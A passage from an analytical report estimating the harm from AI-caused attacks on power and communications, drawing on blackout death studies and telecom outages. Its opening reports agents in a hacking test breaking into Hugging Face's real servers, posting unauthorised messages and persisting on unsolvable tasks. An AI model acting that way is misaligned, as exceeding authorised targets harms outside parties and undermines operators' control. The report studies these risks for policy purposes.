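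Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, after another alert, and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

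A delay that long would greatly increase the earlier estimate of an outage's size, which assumed that the operator switched the AI off after an hour. An AI that kept 100 million people without power for eight days would cause 800 million person-days of outage, more than GovAI's threshold, even if everyone's power returned the moment it stopped. But an actual blackout would prompt a much more urgent search, and the victims could act without waiting for the AI's operator, as Hugging Face did when it removed the agents from its own systems before OpenAI stopped them. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model, however, because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests.

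The incident is weaker evidence about AI agents in ordinary jobs. These agents were already hacking, with reduced safeguards, and going from a practice target to a real one is a smaller change than going from scheduling power stations to attacking them. But the behaviour was not confined to one test. The unauthorised messages began in May, during training, and *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems also left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' website. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards the break-in as a warning of much larger incidents.

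The agents' persistence may be the most relevant finding for infrastructure. According to Forlini, tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of those discussed on the message board. A utility could also unknowingly give an agent an impossible task, such as cutting costs while meeting conflicting limits. An agent that can report failure and stop is safer than one that keeps looking for another way.

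### How much control AI has over power grids

Few grid operators currently give AI much opportunity to cause a blackout by itself. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of operators used AI for planning and maintenance, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators preferred software that gives advice, and American projects were mostly still pilots. Use has probably grown since the survey, but a forecast that a person checks is very different from a command sent straight to a switch, and the danger of depending on AI is still mostly in the future.

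AI has more authority in some other systems. Since 2018, Google has let AI adjust the cooling in some of its data centres, within limits that staff set. Telephone companies grade their automation on a scale from zero, where people do everything, to five, where the network runs itself. China Mobile aimed to reach level four by 2025, where software makes most operating decisions and people mainly set its goals.

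The same shift could happen in electricity through virtual power plants, in which a company manages many home batteries, car chargers and thermostats together. CSIS says that recent advances in AI make it possible to coordinate millions of such devices in real time, and cites a US government projection that virtual power plants could meet 10–20% of peak demand by 2030. Nobody could approve each command to a million thermostats, so the safeguard would have to be a fixed rule outside the AI's control, like the one for staggering car charging.

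Existing rules require human oversight, but they don't require a person to approve every action. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in critical digital infrastructure. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, override it and stop it. These requirements were set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

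NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America's high-voltage grid, requires certified operators in control rooms. It does not require them to approve every automatic action, which would be far too slow for protective devices. Operators are also a weaker safeguard when the AI advising them is nearly always right, because someone who has accepted its advice a thousand times may barely check it the next time.

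### Data centres as a load on the grid

AI can also disturb a grid through the electricity it uses. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief dips in voltage in under 90 seconds. Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries and generators. Many were set to respond to several dips in quick succession by staying on backup power until someone reconnected them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors.

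The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage and, slightly, its frequency. Operators brought the voltage down without other customers losing power. The protection was sensible for each data centre, but dozens of buildings had the same kind and so responded together. CSIS forecasts that American data centres will need 84 gigawatts by 2030. If 5% of that demand disconnected at once, the grid would lose 4.2 gigawatts, almost three times as much as in Virginia.

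Someone could also cause such changes deliberately. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) reviews grid security, including both the large, variable loads of AI data centres and attacks that manipulate demand.

Switching off a dangerous AI could cause a smaller version of this problem. If the AI were running in several large data centres in one region, stopping all its work within seconds would remove much of their electricity demand, though idle computers would still draw some power. The operator could avoid this by first cutting the AI's access to outside networks and then reducing its computing load over several minutes.

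## Deaths and other harm recorded in long power cuts

No known cyberattack has caused a long blackout, so the best evidence on how many people one would kill comes from power cuts with other causes. A patient whose oxygen machine stops is in the same danger whether a hacker, a hurricane or a software fault disabled the grid. But hurricanes and cold also kill people directly, and researchers have found it hard to separate those deaths from the ones caused by the loss of power.

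Researchers count these deaths in two ways. Health officials usually count the deaths that a doctor or coroner has linked to the event. This works well for carbon monoxide poisoning but misses, for example, a fatal heart attack on the stairs of a building whose lift has stopped. Statisticians instead estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. This estimate includes deaths that nobody connected with the power cut, but it can't identify them, and it is unreliable when the excess is small compared with ordinary variation.

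### New York, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while alarm software in the local control room was not working. The resulting blackout spread to New York City just after 4 p.m., on a day with temperatures above 90°F (32°C). Some neighbourhoods had power again by early the next morning, and the whole city had it by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

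In *Lights out* (2012), Anderson and Bell modelled daily deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005, allowing for the weather, season and day of the week. They compared deaths on the two days of the blackout with the model's prediction and estimated about 90 excess deaths, an increase of 28%. The city had reported six deaths, mostly from carbon monoxide, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012).

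Accidental deaths rose by 122% and non-accidental deaths by 25%. Accidents normally cause only a small share of deaths, so most of the 90 people must have died of illness. Both percentages are uncertain because the blackout affected only two calendar days. The 95% interval for the rise in non-accidental deaths runs from 12% to 41%, so the true toll could easily have been 50% lower or higher.

Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, which suggests that the blackout killed people who would otherwise have lived longer. If some of the victims had been so ill that they would have died within days anyway, deaths should have fallen below normal soon afterwards.

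### Texas, February 2021

The Texas power cuts lasted longer and came in dangerous cold. Power stations and gas wells froze while demand for heating rose, and the grid operator cut off millions of customers to prevent a complete collapse. *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas*, from the University of Houston's Hobby School of Public Affairs, reports a survey of 1,500 residents of the counties on the main Texas grid. About 69% had lost power during the week, for an average of 42 hours, and 49% had lost running water.

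The state's final count was 246 deaths. Texas DSHS (2021), the state health department, searched death certificates for mentions of the storm and for likely causes such as hypothermia, and included a death only if a medical certifier confirmed the link. Svitek (2022) reports that the department classed 148 deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible. The total includes 22 deaths on hazardous roads, most of which would probably have happened without the power cut.

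Independent estimates are about three times as high. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in a single week of February 2021, with a range of 426 to 978. It predicted the normal number from weekly deaths in 2015 to 2019 and left out deaths from COVID-19. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who advised on that analysis, later put the toll at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022).

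Karlinsky blames the power cuts more than the cold because neighbouring states had bad weather, mostly kept their power and saw no similar rise in deaths. This is good evidence, but those states have far fewer people. In Oklahoma, which has less than a seventh of Texas's population, a proportional rise would have been about 95 deaths, which ordinary weekly variation could hide. The method can miss a toll of this size. BuzzFeed News found no clear excess of deaths when it applied the method to Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017.

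Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* by comparing nursing homes within Texas. They followed 45,439 long-term residents of 1,174 homes, 231 of which had reported losing power or water. Two to five weeks after the storm, weekly mortality in those homes, from a base of about half a percent, was 0.13 percentage points higher than the trend in the other homes would predict. Some of the harm therefore seems to have occurred well after the power was back.

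In homes that lost both power and water, the difference was 0.60 points, enough to double the usual death rate. Downer and colleagues found no significant difference in homes that lost only one of the two. The interval for homes that lost both is very wide, from 0.04 to 1.16 points, and the homes did not report how long their outages lasted. But the result fits the idea that people can cope much better with one failed service than with two.

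### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its grid. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) found in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* that by the end of the year, households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. The official death count stood at 64.

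Kishore and colleagues asked 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018 whether anyone had died. Of the 9,522 household members, 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of December. This death rate was 62% above the official rate for the same months of 2016, equivalent to an estimated 4,645 excess deaths across the island (95% interval 793 to 8,498).

The interval is wide because each death in the sample represents about 320 on the island. The 38 deaths were about 15 more than normal, and with five fewer the estimate would have been about 3,050. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, since no one was left in their households to interview. Adjusting for this and for household sizes raised the estimate to 5,740.

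*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) used death records, which gave it thousands of deaths to analyze. It estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290, and the government adopted this estimate as its official toll. The estimate is well inside the survey's interval, so the two do not contradict each other. Most of the gap between them could be due to chance in who was sampled. The dates don't explain it, because the lower estimate covers two more months.

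Death records also don't show how many people were still living on the island. Many had left after the storm, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the same number of death certificates implies a larger excess. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues estimated about 1,200 excess deaths when they ignored the departures and about 3,000 when they allowed for them. They preferred the higher figure, which is reasonable because so many people had left, but the result then depends heavily on an estimate of migration. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* makes a simple comparison and reports 1,650 more deaths in roughly six months than in the same period a year earlier.

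It is less clear how many of these people died because they had no power. Santos-Burgoa's team said more research was needed to determine how the hurricane was involved in the 2,975 deaths, according to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying*. In the household survey, relatives blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted medical care, and nearly a tenth directly on the hurricane.

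Kishore and colleagues found no large or significant link between remoteness and the death rate in Puerto Rico after the hurricane. In the most remote areas, 83% of households had no electricity from the hurricane to the end of the year, so those areas should have had the highest death rates if the length of the power cut had been the main cause. With only 38 deaths, they could easily have missed a link, but the result is a reason not to attribute every death in Puerto Rico after the hurricane to lack of electricity.

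### What people die of

Power cuts threaten lives most directly by stopping medical equipment. According to the NYC Health Department, 7.6% of New York City households include someone who uses electric medical equipment. Batteries for a home oxygen machine or ventilator typically last hours. Dialysis patients usually need treatment three times a week, at clinics that need power and a lot of clean water. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 25 people in Texas died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they could not get dialysis or oxygen.

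Cold killed far more people there. Hypothermia and other injuries from the cold caused 161 of the state's 246 deaths, and most of the victims were at least 60. Cold also strains the heart, and BuzzFeed News found a spike in deaths from cardiovascular disease that week. The state's count would include few of those deaths unless somebody had linked the heart attack to the storm. In summer, heat does similar damage when a power cut stops fans and air conditioning.

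People trying to cope with a power cut can poison themselves with carbon monoxide, an odorless gas that generators, grills and ovens produce. Among Texans who stayed at home without power, 26% heated their homes with a gas oven or cooktop, 8% used a grill or smoker indoors and 5% used an outdoor propane heater indoors, according to the Hobby School of Public Affairs. Carbon monoxide killed 19 people in the state and fires killed 10.

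Delayed care is harder to count but probably matters more as an outage goes on. In Puerto Rico, 14.4% of households had trouble getting medicines and 8.6% found medical facilities closed. In the most remote areas, 8.8% could not reach emergency services by phone. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of climbing stairs as possible reasons for the extra deaths in New York. These are the researchers' theories, since the death records don't show what each person was doing.

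The danger that would grow most in a very long outage is unsafe water, which can enter pipes that have lost pressure. In New York in 2003, buildings of more than six floors lost the pumps that supply their drinking water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. None of the outages in New York, Texas and Puerto Rico led to a large epidemic of waterborne disease, because New York's was too short and the other two places could bring in bottled water from outside.

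The causes of death in Puerto Rico fit this picture fairly well. After allowing for migration, *A closer look at indirect causes of death after hurricane Maria* found excess deaths from heart disease, diabetes, kidney failure, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), pneumonia and influenza, and Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases, but not from cancer. A diabetic without refrigerated insulin can die within days, but a few months of disruption may not change when most cancer patients die. The sepsis deaths could have been caused by either dirty water or late treatment.

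### Deaths per person-day

Dividing deaths by person-days without power makes outages of different sizes comparable. In New York, about 8 million people were without power for roughly a day, or 8 to 10 million person-days. In Puerto Rico, about 3.3 million people were without power for an average of 84 days, or about 280 million person-days. In Texas, 69% of about 27 million people lost power for an average of 42 hours, or about 33 million person-days.

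| Outage and source | Deaths | Person-days | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Anderson and Bell | About 90 | 8 to 10 million | 9 to 11 |
| Texas, Texas DSHS | 246 | 33 million | 7 |
| Texas, BuzzFeed News | 702 (426 to 978) | 33 million | 21 (13 to 30) |
| Puerto Rico, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues | 2,975 | 280 million | 11 |
| Puerto Rico, Kishore and colleagues | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | 280 million | 17 (3 to 30) |

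New York and the Puerto Rican death records both give about 10 deaths per million person-days. About 23 of every million Americans die on an ordinary day, so this would be an increase of a little over 40%. At this rate, a blackout that met GovAI's threshold of 100 million people for a week would cause about 7,000 deaths, enough to count as a catastrophe by the test of thousands killed. US regulators use a value of about $10 million per life, which would put the loss from deaths alone at about $70 billion.

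The agreement between New York and Puerto Rico may well be chance. New York's true toll could have been half the estimate, and Puerto Rico's would be well under half if the allowance for migration were wrong. The Puerto Rican death count also runs to February, while the person-days stop in December. If an average of a third of the population had no power in January and February, Puerto Rico's rate would fall to about 9. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain, which also gives a rate of about 9, but the interval runs from 28 to 300 deaths and the excess was no longer clear after a week.

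The widest range in the table, 3 to 30, gives between 2,000 and 21,000 deaths for GovAI's blackout. Any toll in that range would count as "thousands", so the conclusion that such a blackout could be a catastrophe doesn't depend much on which estimate is right. A toll of one million would require a rate almost 50 times the highest in the table.

Weather and storm damage also affect the rates. Maria blocked roads, destroyed homes and damaged clinics, so some of the deaths would have happened even with a working grid. Subtracting them would bring Puerto Rico's rate below 10. New York had no storm, but the heat made losing air conditioning more dangerous than it would have been in October. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on deaths in the Tokyo area, and stresses that the season and the cause of an outage matter. An attacker who could choose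 the date would choose a cold week, which makes Texas the more relevant case. BuzzFeed News's estimate for Texas implies about 15,000 deaths in a week-long blackout of 100 million people.

The rate should also rise once backups fail. Many of the stocks of diesel, water and medicine that protect people on the first day are gone after a week. The nursing homes that lost both power and water suggest how much worse the harm gets when a second service stops. In a small outage, trucks can bring diesel and water from the next county, which would itself be short of both in a blackout affecting 100 million people.

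There is less evidence that wider outages are more dangerous per person. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* examined outages of at least eight hours among older Americans in 2018. Emergency admissions for breathing problems rose by 2.5% on the same day when at least 1% of a county's customers lost power, and by 6.7% when at least 5% did. But these figures are averages over everyone in the county, most of whom still had power, so the rise would be larger with five times as many people affected even if the danger to each of them were the same.

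Puerto Rico's outage lasted months but had about the same death rate per person-day as one that lasted a day, which is a counterexample to the rate rising with duration. One explanation is that an effect that raises the rate over time was cancelled out by one that lowers it. The frailest people are at risk in the first hours, so the rate may start high and then fall as families find a generator, move in with relatives or leave. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that Florida nursing homes that lost power in Hurricane Irma had about 25% higher mortality after a week but about 10% higher after a month.

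The other explanation is outside help. Ships and aircraft restocked Puerto Rico with fuel, food and generators, and some of the people who left could go to the mainland, where services still worked. Crews also reconnected hospitals before most homes. In a larger blackout, fewer unaffected places could send help or take people in. The rate of 10 is therefore a reasonable estimate for the first few days of a very large blackout, but probably too low for its third or fourth week.

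### Ukraine's winters without reliable power

Besides causing deaths, long power cuts could stop a society from functioning. Ukraine is the best test of this. Russia began systematic missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's grid in October 2022 and has continued them for four years. On 23 November 2022, strikes disconnected all of the country's operating nuclear plants, and most Ukrainians lost power. In 2024, Russia destroyed or disabled about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand.

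The winter of 2025–26 was probably the hardest. In January 2026, an attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, around half of the city's total, without heating in temperatures far below freezing. Many of these buildings get their heat piped from central plants, so a family with its own generator could still be cold. The government declared an emergency in the energy sector, and the mayor urged residents to leave temporarily if they had somewhere else to go.

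Ukraine nevertheless kept its government, army, railway and banking system working. The economy shrank by almost 30% in 2022, mainly because of the invasion, but grew by more than 5% in 2023. Grid companies rationed electricity by cutting off districts in turn, usually on a published schedule, so people knew when they could cook, charge batteries and pump water. The government opened thousands of heated shelters with electricity and internet access, and shops and clinics bought generators.

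This record is strong evidence that losing much of a grid does not quickly bring down a society. It is weaker evidence about a complete blackout, because most Ukrainians had electricity for part of most days. Person-days without power are a poor way to compare rationing with a continuous outage. If 30 million people lack power for eight hours a day, they accumulate 700 million person-days in 70 days, the same total as GovAI's blackout, but a refrigerator, a water tank or a phone can last eight hours without power and not a week.

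Ukraine has also had a lot of help. It connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022 and has imported electricity ever since, and foreign governments have sent transformers, generators and money. Millions of people, many of them children or elderly people, moved abroad. A country whose neighbours had lost power at the same time could not count on any of this.

In other respects, Ukraine's position is worse than that of a country attacked by a non-replicating AI that has since been switched off, because missiles destroy equipment and Russia can hit a power station again after engineers repair it. Ukraine has coped with repeated attacks and heavy damage, which suggests that a rich country with mostly intact equipment could survive a blackout of a week or two as a society, even if thousands of people died.

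Nobody can say with much confidence how many Ukrainians have died for lack of power. Estimating excess deaths requires a reliable population figure. Ukraine's population is uncertain, as Puerto Rico's was, but on a much larger scale, because millions of people are refugees abroad and millions more live under occupation. Researchers would also have to separate deaths caused by cold flats from those caused by the fighting, closed hospitals and years of stress.

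### Cuba's grid collapses

Cuba has old power stations, too little fuel and much less outside help than it once had. On 18 October 2024, its largest power station failed and the whole grid collapsed, cutting off about 10 million people. The grid failed again several times while engineers were restarting it, and most customers waited days for power. By September 2025, Cuba had had five nationwide collapses in less than a year. Between collapses, many provinces had power cuts for much of the day.

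There seem to be no reliable figures for deaths from Cuba's blackouts. Those deaths are hard to separate from deaths caused by Hurricane Oscar, which killed several people in eastern Cuba during the first collapse, or by existing shortages of food and medicine. More than a million Cubans have emigrated since 2021, so the number of deaths to expect without the blackouts is also uncertain. Many deaths may have gone uncounted, as they did in New York, where the official count missed more than nine in ten of the estimated deaths despite the city's good records. Families lost the food in their refrigerators and cooked over charcoal or wood, and some people protested in the streets, but the government stayed in control. Cuba's experience adds to the evidence that a state can survive repeated blackouts of several days, even when it is poor and has little help.

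## What happens when telephone, internet and payment networks fail

Long power cuts usually stop telephones and card machines too, so the deaths in New York, Texas and Puerto Rico don't show how much harm comes from losing communications alone. Several recent failures are better evidence because the electricity mostly stayed on. Some caused large financial losses, and one caused deaths within a day. Most people coped by using Wi-Fi, another company's network or cash, but Wi-Fi, phone networks and cash machines all need electricity.

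### Rogers, Canada, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, began losing service across the country at 4:58 a.m. on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted 26 hours, according to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review by Xona Partners for Canada's telecommunications regulator.

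Rogers staff were upgrading the core of the network, the central routers that direct all its traffic. While cleaning up the settings on some outer routers, they deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers sent to the core. The core routers had no overload limit of their own, so the excess information crashed them within minutes. Mobile and fixed services shared this core, so customers who bought both from Rogers lost both. Emergency calls to 9-1-1 failed. Debit card payments also failed, even for customers of other telephone companies, because the payment network Interac depended on Rogers.

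Rogers had rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk software downgraded the sixth to low risk, so staff skipped laboratory tests and senior approval. A utility could make the same mistake by relaxing its checks on an AI after months of good results.

Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, even though nothing was broken. Its engineers normally reached distant routers through a management network that ran over the failed core, so they had to travel to the sites. They also relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send them competitors' SIM cards.

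### Optus, Australia, September 2025

Australia's emergency number is Triple Zero, and 85% of calls to it come from mobile phones, according to iTnews' *Labor orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation*. On 18 September 2025, many Triple Zero calls failed for almost 14 hours on the network of Optus, the country's second-largest operator. The failure affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales, according to Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025).

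TelSoc's *News and Events* describes a review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott. Optus was about to upgrade a firewall and told its contractor, Nokia, to lock a gateway that carried calls. None of the six previous upgrades in the programme had involved locking a gateway. Nokia then followed an old procedure that did not divert traffic first. Ordinary calls soon went through another gateway, but each emergency call needed a fresh attempt to register, and many phones never got a working route.

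A phone that can't reach its own network is supposed to place an emergency call through any other network, which engineers call camping on. Optus phones had ten seconds to connect before trying something else, while other Australian operators allowed 150 to 600 seconds. Optus had shortened the time because one model of phone had trouble reconnecting after a failed emergency call. Some phones also lost time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed. Camping on could take 40 to 60 seconds, and Schott thought callers were unlikely to wait that long in silence, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*.

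Of 605 emergency calls, 455 never connected. Of the rest, 84 connected by another route within Optus and 66 through a competitor. Optus missed the problem because its monitoring used national totals, in which a failure in a few states barely showed. Five customers rang to report it, but the staff who answered followed a script and did not pass the reports on. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* explains that the national emergency call centre missed it too, because 66 extra calls from other networks over 14 hours were too few to stand out. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m. Nokia received the order to unlock the gateway, and calls worked again within minutes.

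Early reports linked four deaths to the outage. According to Information Age, Optus later said police had linked only two. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* reports that a Senate inquiry referred to several deaths in its final report, a year after the outage. The telecommunications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency call obligations. A link between a death and a failed call does not prove that an ambulance would have saved the person.

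The two deaths allow a very rough estimate of how many people would die if a whole country lost its emergency number. Australians make roughly 30,000 Triple Zero calls a day. If all of them failed, and two callers in every 455 died as a result, about 130 people would die each day, or 5 per million people. This is half the rate in the New York and Puerto Rican power cuts, which was about 10 per million people per day. But because the estimate is based on only two deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 17 per million. People would also find other ways to get help, such as driving to a hospital, though fewer could borrow a working phone.

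Most failed emergency calls do not end in a death. In July 2026, Australia's largest operator, Telstra, carried out 639 welfare checks after emergency calls failed on its network. According to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update*, 230 people replied by text that they needed no help, 170 cases went to the police, and seven people told Telstra they needed help. *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* (Davis, 2024) reports that Optus's larger outage in November 2023 blocked around 2,700 emergency calls.

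### Satellite timing and the Telstra outage

GPS and other navigation satellites broadcast very precise time signals, which telephone networks, banks and power companies use to synchronize their equipment. GPS numbers its weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then restarts at 0, so a receiver with outdated software can calculate a date that is wrong by 1,024 weeks, or nearly 20 years.

Telstra had an outage on 8 July 2026. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which the company commissioned, traces it to a clock server in Melbourne. Engineers had replaced its chassis to fix a power supply. When the server restarted at 2:50 a.m., its GPS card, which lacked an important update, began sending out a date in 2006.

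The network had several clocks so that equipment could ignore a faulty one. But since 2020 the clocks had been able to take the time from one another, even from clocks they were supposed to supply. This allowed a common-mode failure, in which the wrong date went round in a loop until most of the clocks agreed on 2006, and much of the network's equipment then accepted it.

Telstra computers that connect phones to the network began to restart, and the rest were overloaded as everyone tried to reconnect. The outage affected 8.8 million phone users, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored warning signs before massive outage* (2026). Passenger trains stopped in several areas because the company that runs the tracks uses Telstra's 4G network to talk to drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Australia rail services resuming after Telstra outage*. Information Age's *Telstra suffers major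 mobile outage* reports that hundreds of traffic signals went offline in South Australia and that people could not receive codes for logging in to government services. Telstra advised customers to make calls through apps over Wi-Fi, which was possible because many fixed internet connections still worked.

Most customers with monthly contracts had service again by 12:12 p.m., but engineers were still fixing related problems three days later. Telstra acknowledges in *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* that it had not treated timing as a critical capability. This is common with near-essential systems, which few people think about until they fail.

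The Telstra outage happened while the satellites were working normally, but it shows how much a telephone network depends on correct time. Losing satellite signals would probably do less harm at first, because good receivers contain clocks that stay accurate enough for hours or days. In January 2016, some GPS satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 millionths of a second for around 12 hours. Telephone companies received thousands of alarms and some digital radio broadcasts failed, but no large network collapsed.

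A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International for the US government estimated that losing GPS would cost the country about $1 billion a day, or $3 per person. At that rate, an outage would have to last about 100 days to reach GovAI's threshold of $100 billion.

### Paying without cards

A card payment usually needs a working connection between the shop and the customer's bank. The Nationals' *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction* cites evidence to the Senate that as many as 80,000 businesses had trouble with their payment terminals during the Telstra outage. People with cash could still buy things, but many people now carry little cash, and cash machines need connections too. Some card terminals can store a payment and send it later, but the shop or bank then risks finding that the customer doesn't have the money. Sweden, where people seldom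 use cash, has been working to make such offline payments possible for food, medicine and fuel.

The best evidence on a long loss of payment services comes from Ireland, where a strike closed the main banks for more than six months in 1970. People went on writing cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good, and the economy kept growing. Supermarket staff today know their customers less well, and most customers no longer have a chequebook. But a society with electricity, food and intact bank records can probably find ways to trade for some weeks. Cheques could not replace the records if an attacker destroyed those too, and people would no longer know what they owned or owed.

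### Internet shutdowns in Afghanistan and Iran

Telephone companies usually repair their networks within a day or two, so most of the evidence on longer losses comes from internet shutdowns ordered by governments.

On 29 September 2025, the Taliban cut off almost all internet access in Afghanistan, a country of more than 40 million people, for about 48 hours. Most telephone calls failed too, because they travelled over the same fibre-optic cables. Airlines cancelled flights from Kabul, and banks could not process many transactions. The United Nations was still helping survivors of an earthquake that had killed more than 2,000 people a month earlier, and its staff fell back on radios and a few satellite links. Most Afghans paid for nearly everything in cash, which reduced the effect on trade.

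Iran's government imposed a longer shutdown on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. It cut nearly all connections to the outside world for about three weeks and restricted telephone calls. It cut access again when war with the United States and Israel began at the end of February. Some Iranians used smuggled Starlink satellite internet terminals, which the government tried to jam, and some near the borders connected to foreign mobile networks. Iran had also built a domestic network that works without foreign connections, so banks and local apps could return much sooner than foreign websites. Security forces killed thousands of protesters in January, and nobody has separately counted any deaths caused by failed calls for help.

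NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, estimated that the January shutdown cost Iran more than $37 million a day. Its calculator builds on a method that multiplies a country's daily output by the share that depends on the internet and by the number of days. That is about 40 cents per person per day, or roughly 3% of the country's output. GovAI's figure for a blackout, $143 per person per day, is about 60% of daily American output per person. The two estimates use different methods, but a gap this large suggests that losing electricity does far more economic damage than losing the internet.

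The method overstates losses by counting postponed purchases as lost, and understates them by leaving out longer-term damage, such as investors moving their money elsewhere. It also assumes that the tenth day costs the same as the first, although a small online shop may survive one day without customers and go bankrupt after ten.

Estimates for richer countries are higher. NetBlocks estimated that the Rogers outage cost C$142 million, or about US$8 per customer per day. The $7 billion estimate for Microsoft's November outage works out to about $16 per user. At those rates, 100 million people without service for a week would lose about $6 billion to $11 billion. That loss would meet SB 53's monetary threshold but would be only about a tenth of GovAI's $100 billion.

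Government-ordered shutdowns may understate the harm an attacker could do. A government usually keeps its own communications working, can restore service by giving an order, and has reason to spare the banks. An attack might have none of these limits. But shutdowns can be harsher in one respect, because governments jam satellite links and threaten people who use them, whereas after an attack they would hand out satellite terminals.

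### Power and communications depend on each other

The substitutes that people used in Canada and Australia would mostly fail in a blackout, some at once and others when their batteries or diesel ran out. Power companies use communications to read instruments, operate distant switches and direct repair crews. Many have private lines and radio systems for their most important sites, but crews often use ordinary mobile phones. In principle, a blackout and a communications failure could therefore each make the other worse.

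Researchers often cite the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. At 3:01 a.m., electricity jumped from an overloaded Swiss power line to a tree, and the line disconnected. About ten minutes later, the Swiss coordinators telephoned Italy's grid operator and asked it to reduce imports, which were supplying about a quarter of the country's demand. The reduction was too small. A second Swiss line failed at 3:25, and the remaining connections to Italy disconnected within seconds. Italy's own power stations could not make up the difference, and by 3:28 almost the whole country except Sardinia had lost power.

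In 2010, the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues used this blackout to introduce an influential mathematical model in the journal *Nature*. They wrote that failed power stations shut down parts of the internet, which caused more power stations to fail. In their model, each node depends on a node in the other network to work, and removing a fairly small number of nodes can make both networks collapse.

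The evidence that communications failures spread the blackout in Italy is weak. The claim rests on an earlier study that combined maps of the Italian grid and a research internet network and simulated failures between them. The study did not record this happening in the actual blackout. European grid operators investigated and attributed the collapse to overloaded lines, falling frequency and generators that disconnected too early. The timing also counts against the claim, because the grid collapsed less than three minutes after losing its foreign connections, while most telephone and control equipment could still run on batteries.

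Later research also casts doubt on the model's main lesson. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues simulated the flow of electricity more realistically and found that connecting a grid to a communications network can make large blackouts less likely, because operators can see a problem and respond to it. The result depended on how the two networks were connected, and the benefit shrinks if the control equipment stops working as soon as local power fails.

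Communications could have mattered more during the restart, when engineers had to coordinate power stations and substations for hours while batteries ran down. Accounts of the Italian restoration mention lost links to substations, which made remote switching harder, but they don't show how much this delayed the restoration. The Rogers outage is clearer evidence that repairs slow down when engineers depend on the network they are repairing. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency staff backup service from other companies. A power company would need more than this, because other companies' mobile networks may fail in the same blackout, and satellite phones need a way to recharge.

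## How quickly services are restored

After the operator of a non-replicating AI switches it off, the remaining harm depends on how long repairs take. Repairs could take hours if the AI only opened switches, or more than a year if it destroyed large transformers. The best recent evidence on quick repairs comes from 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity within half a minute. Neither an attack nor AI caused the blackout, but engineers had to restart both countries' grids, as they would after a cyberattack that left the equipment intact.

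### Why the Iberian grid collapsed

A grid has to keep both its voltage and its frequency within limits. Voltage tends to rise when the grid has too much reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Power stations and devices called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power.

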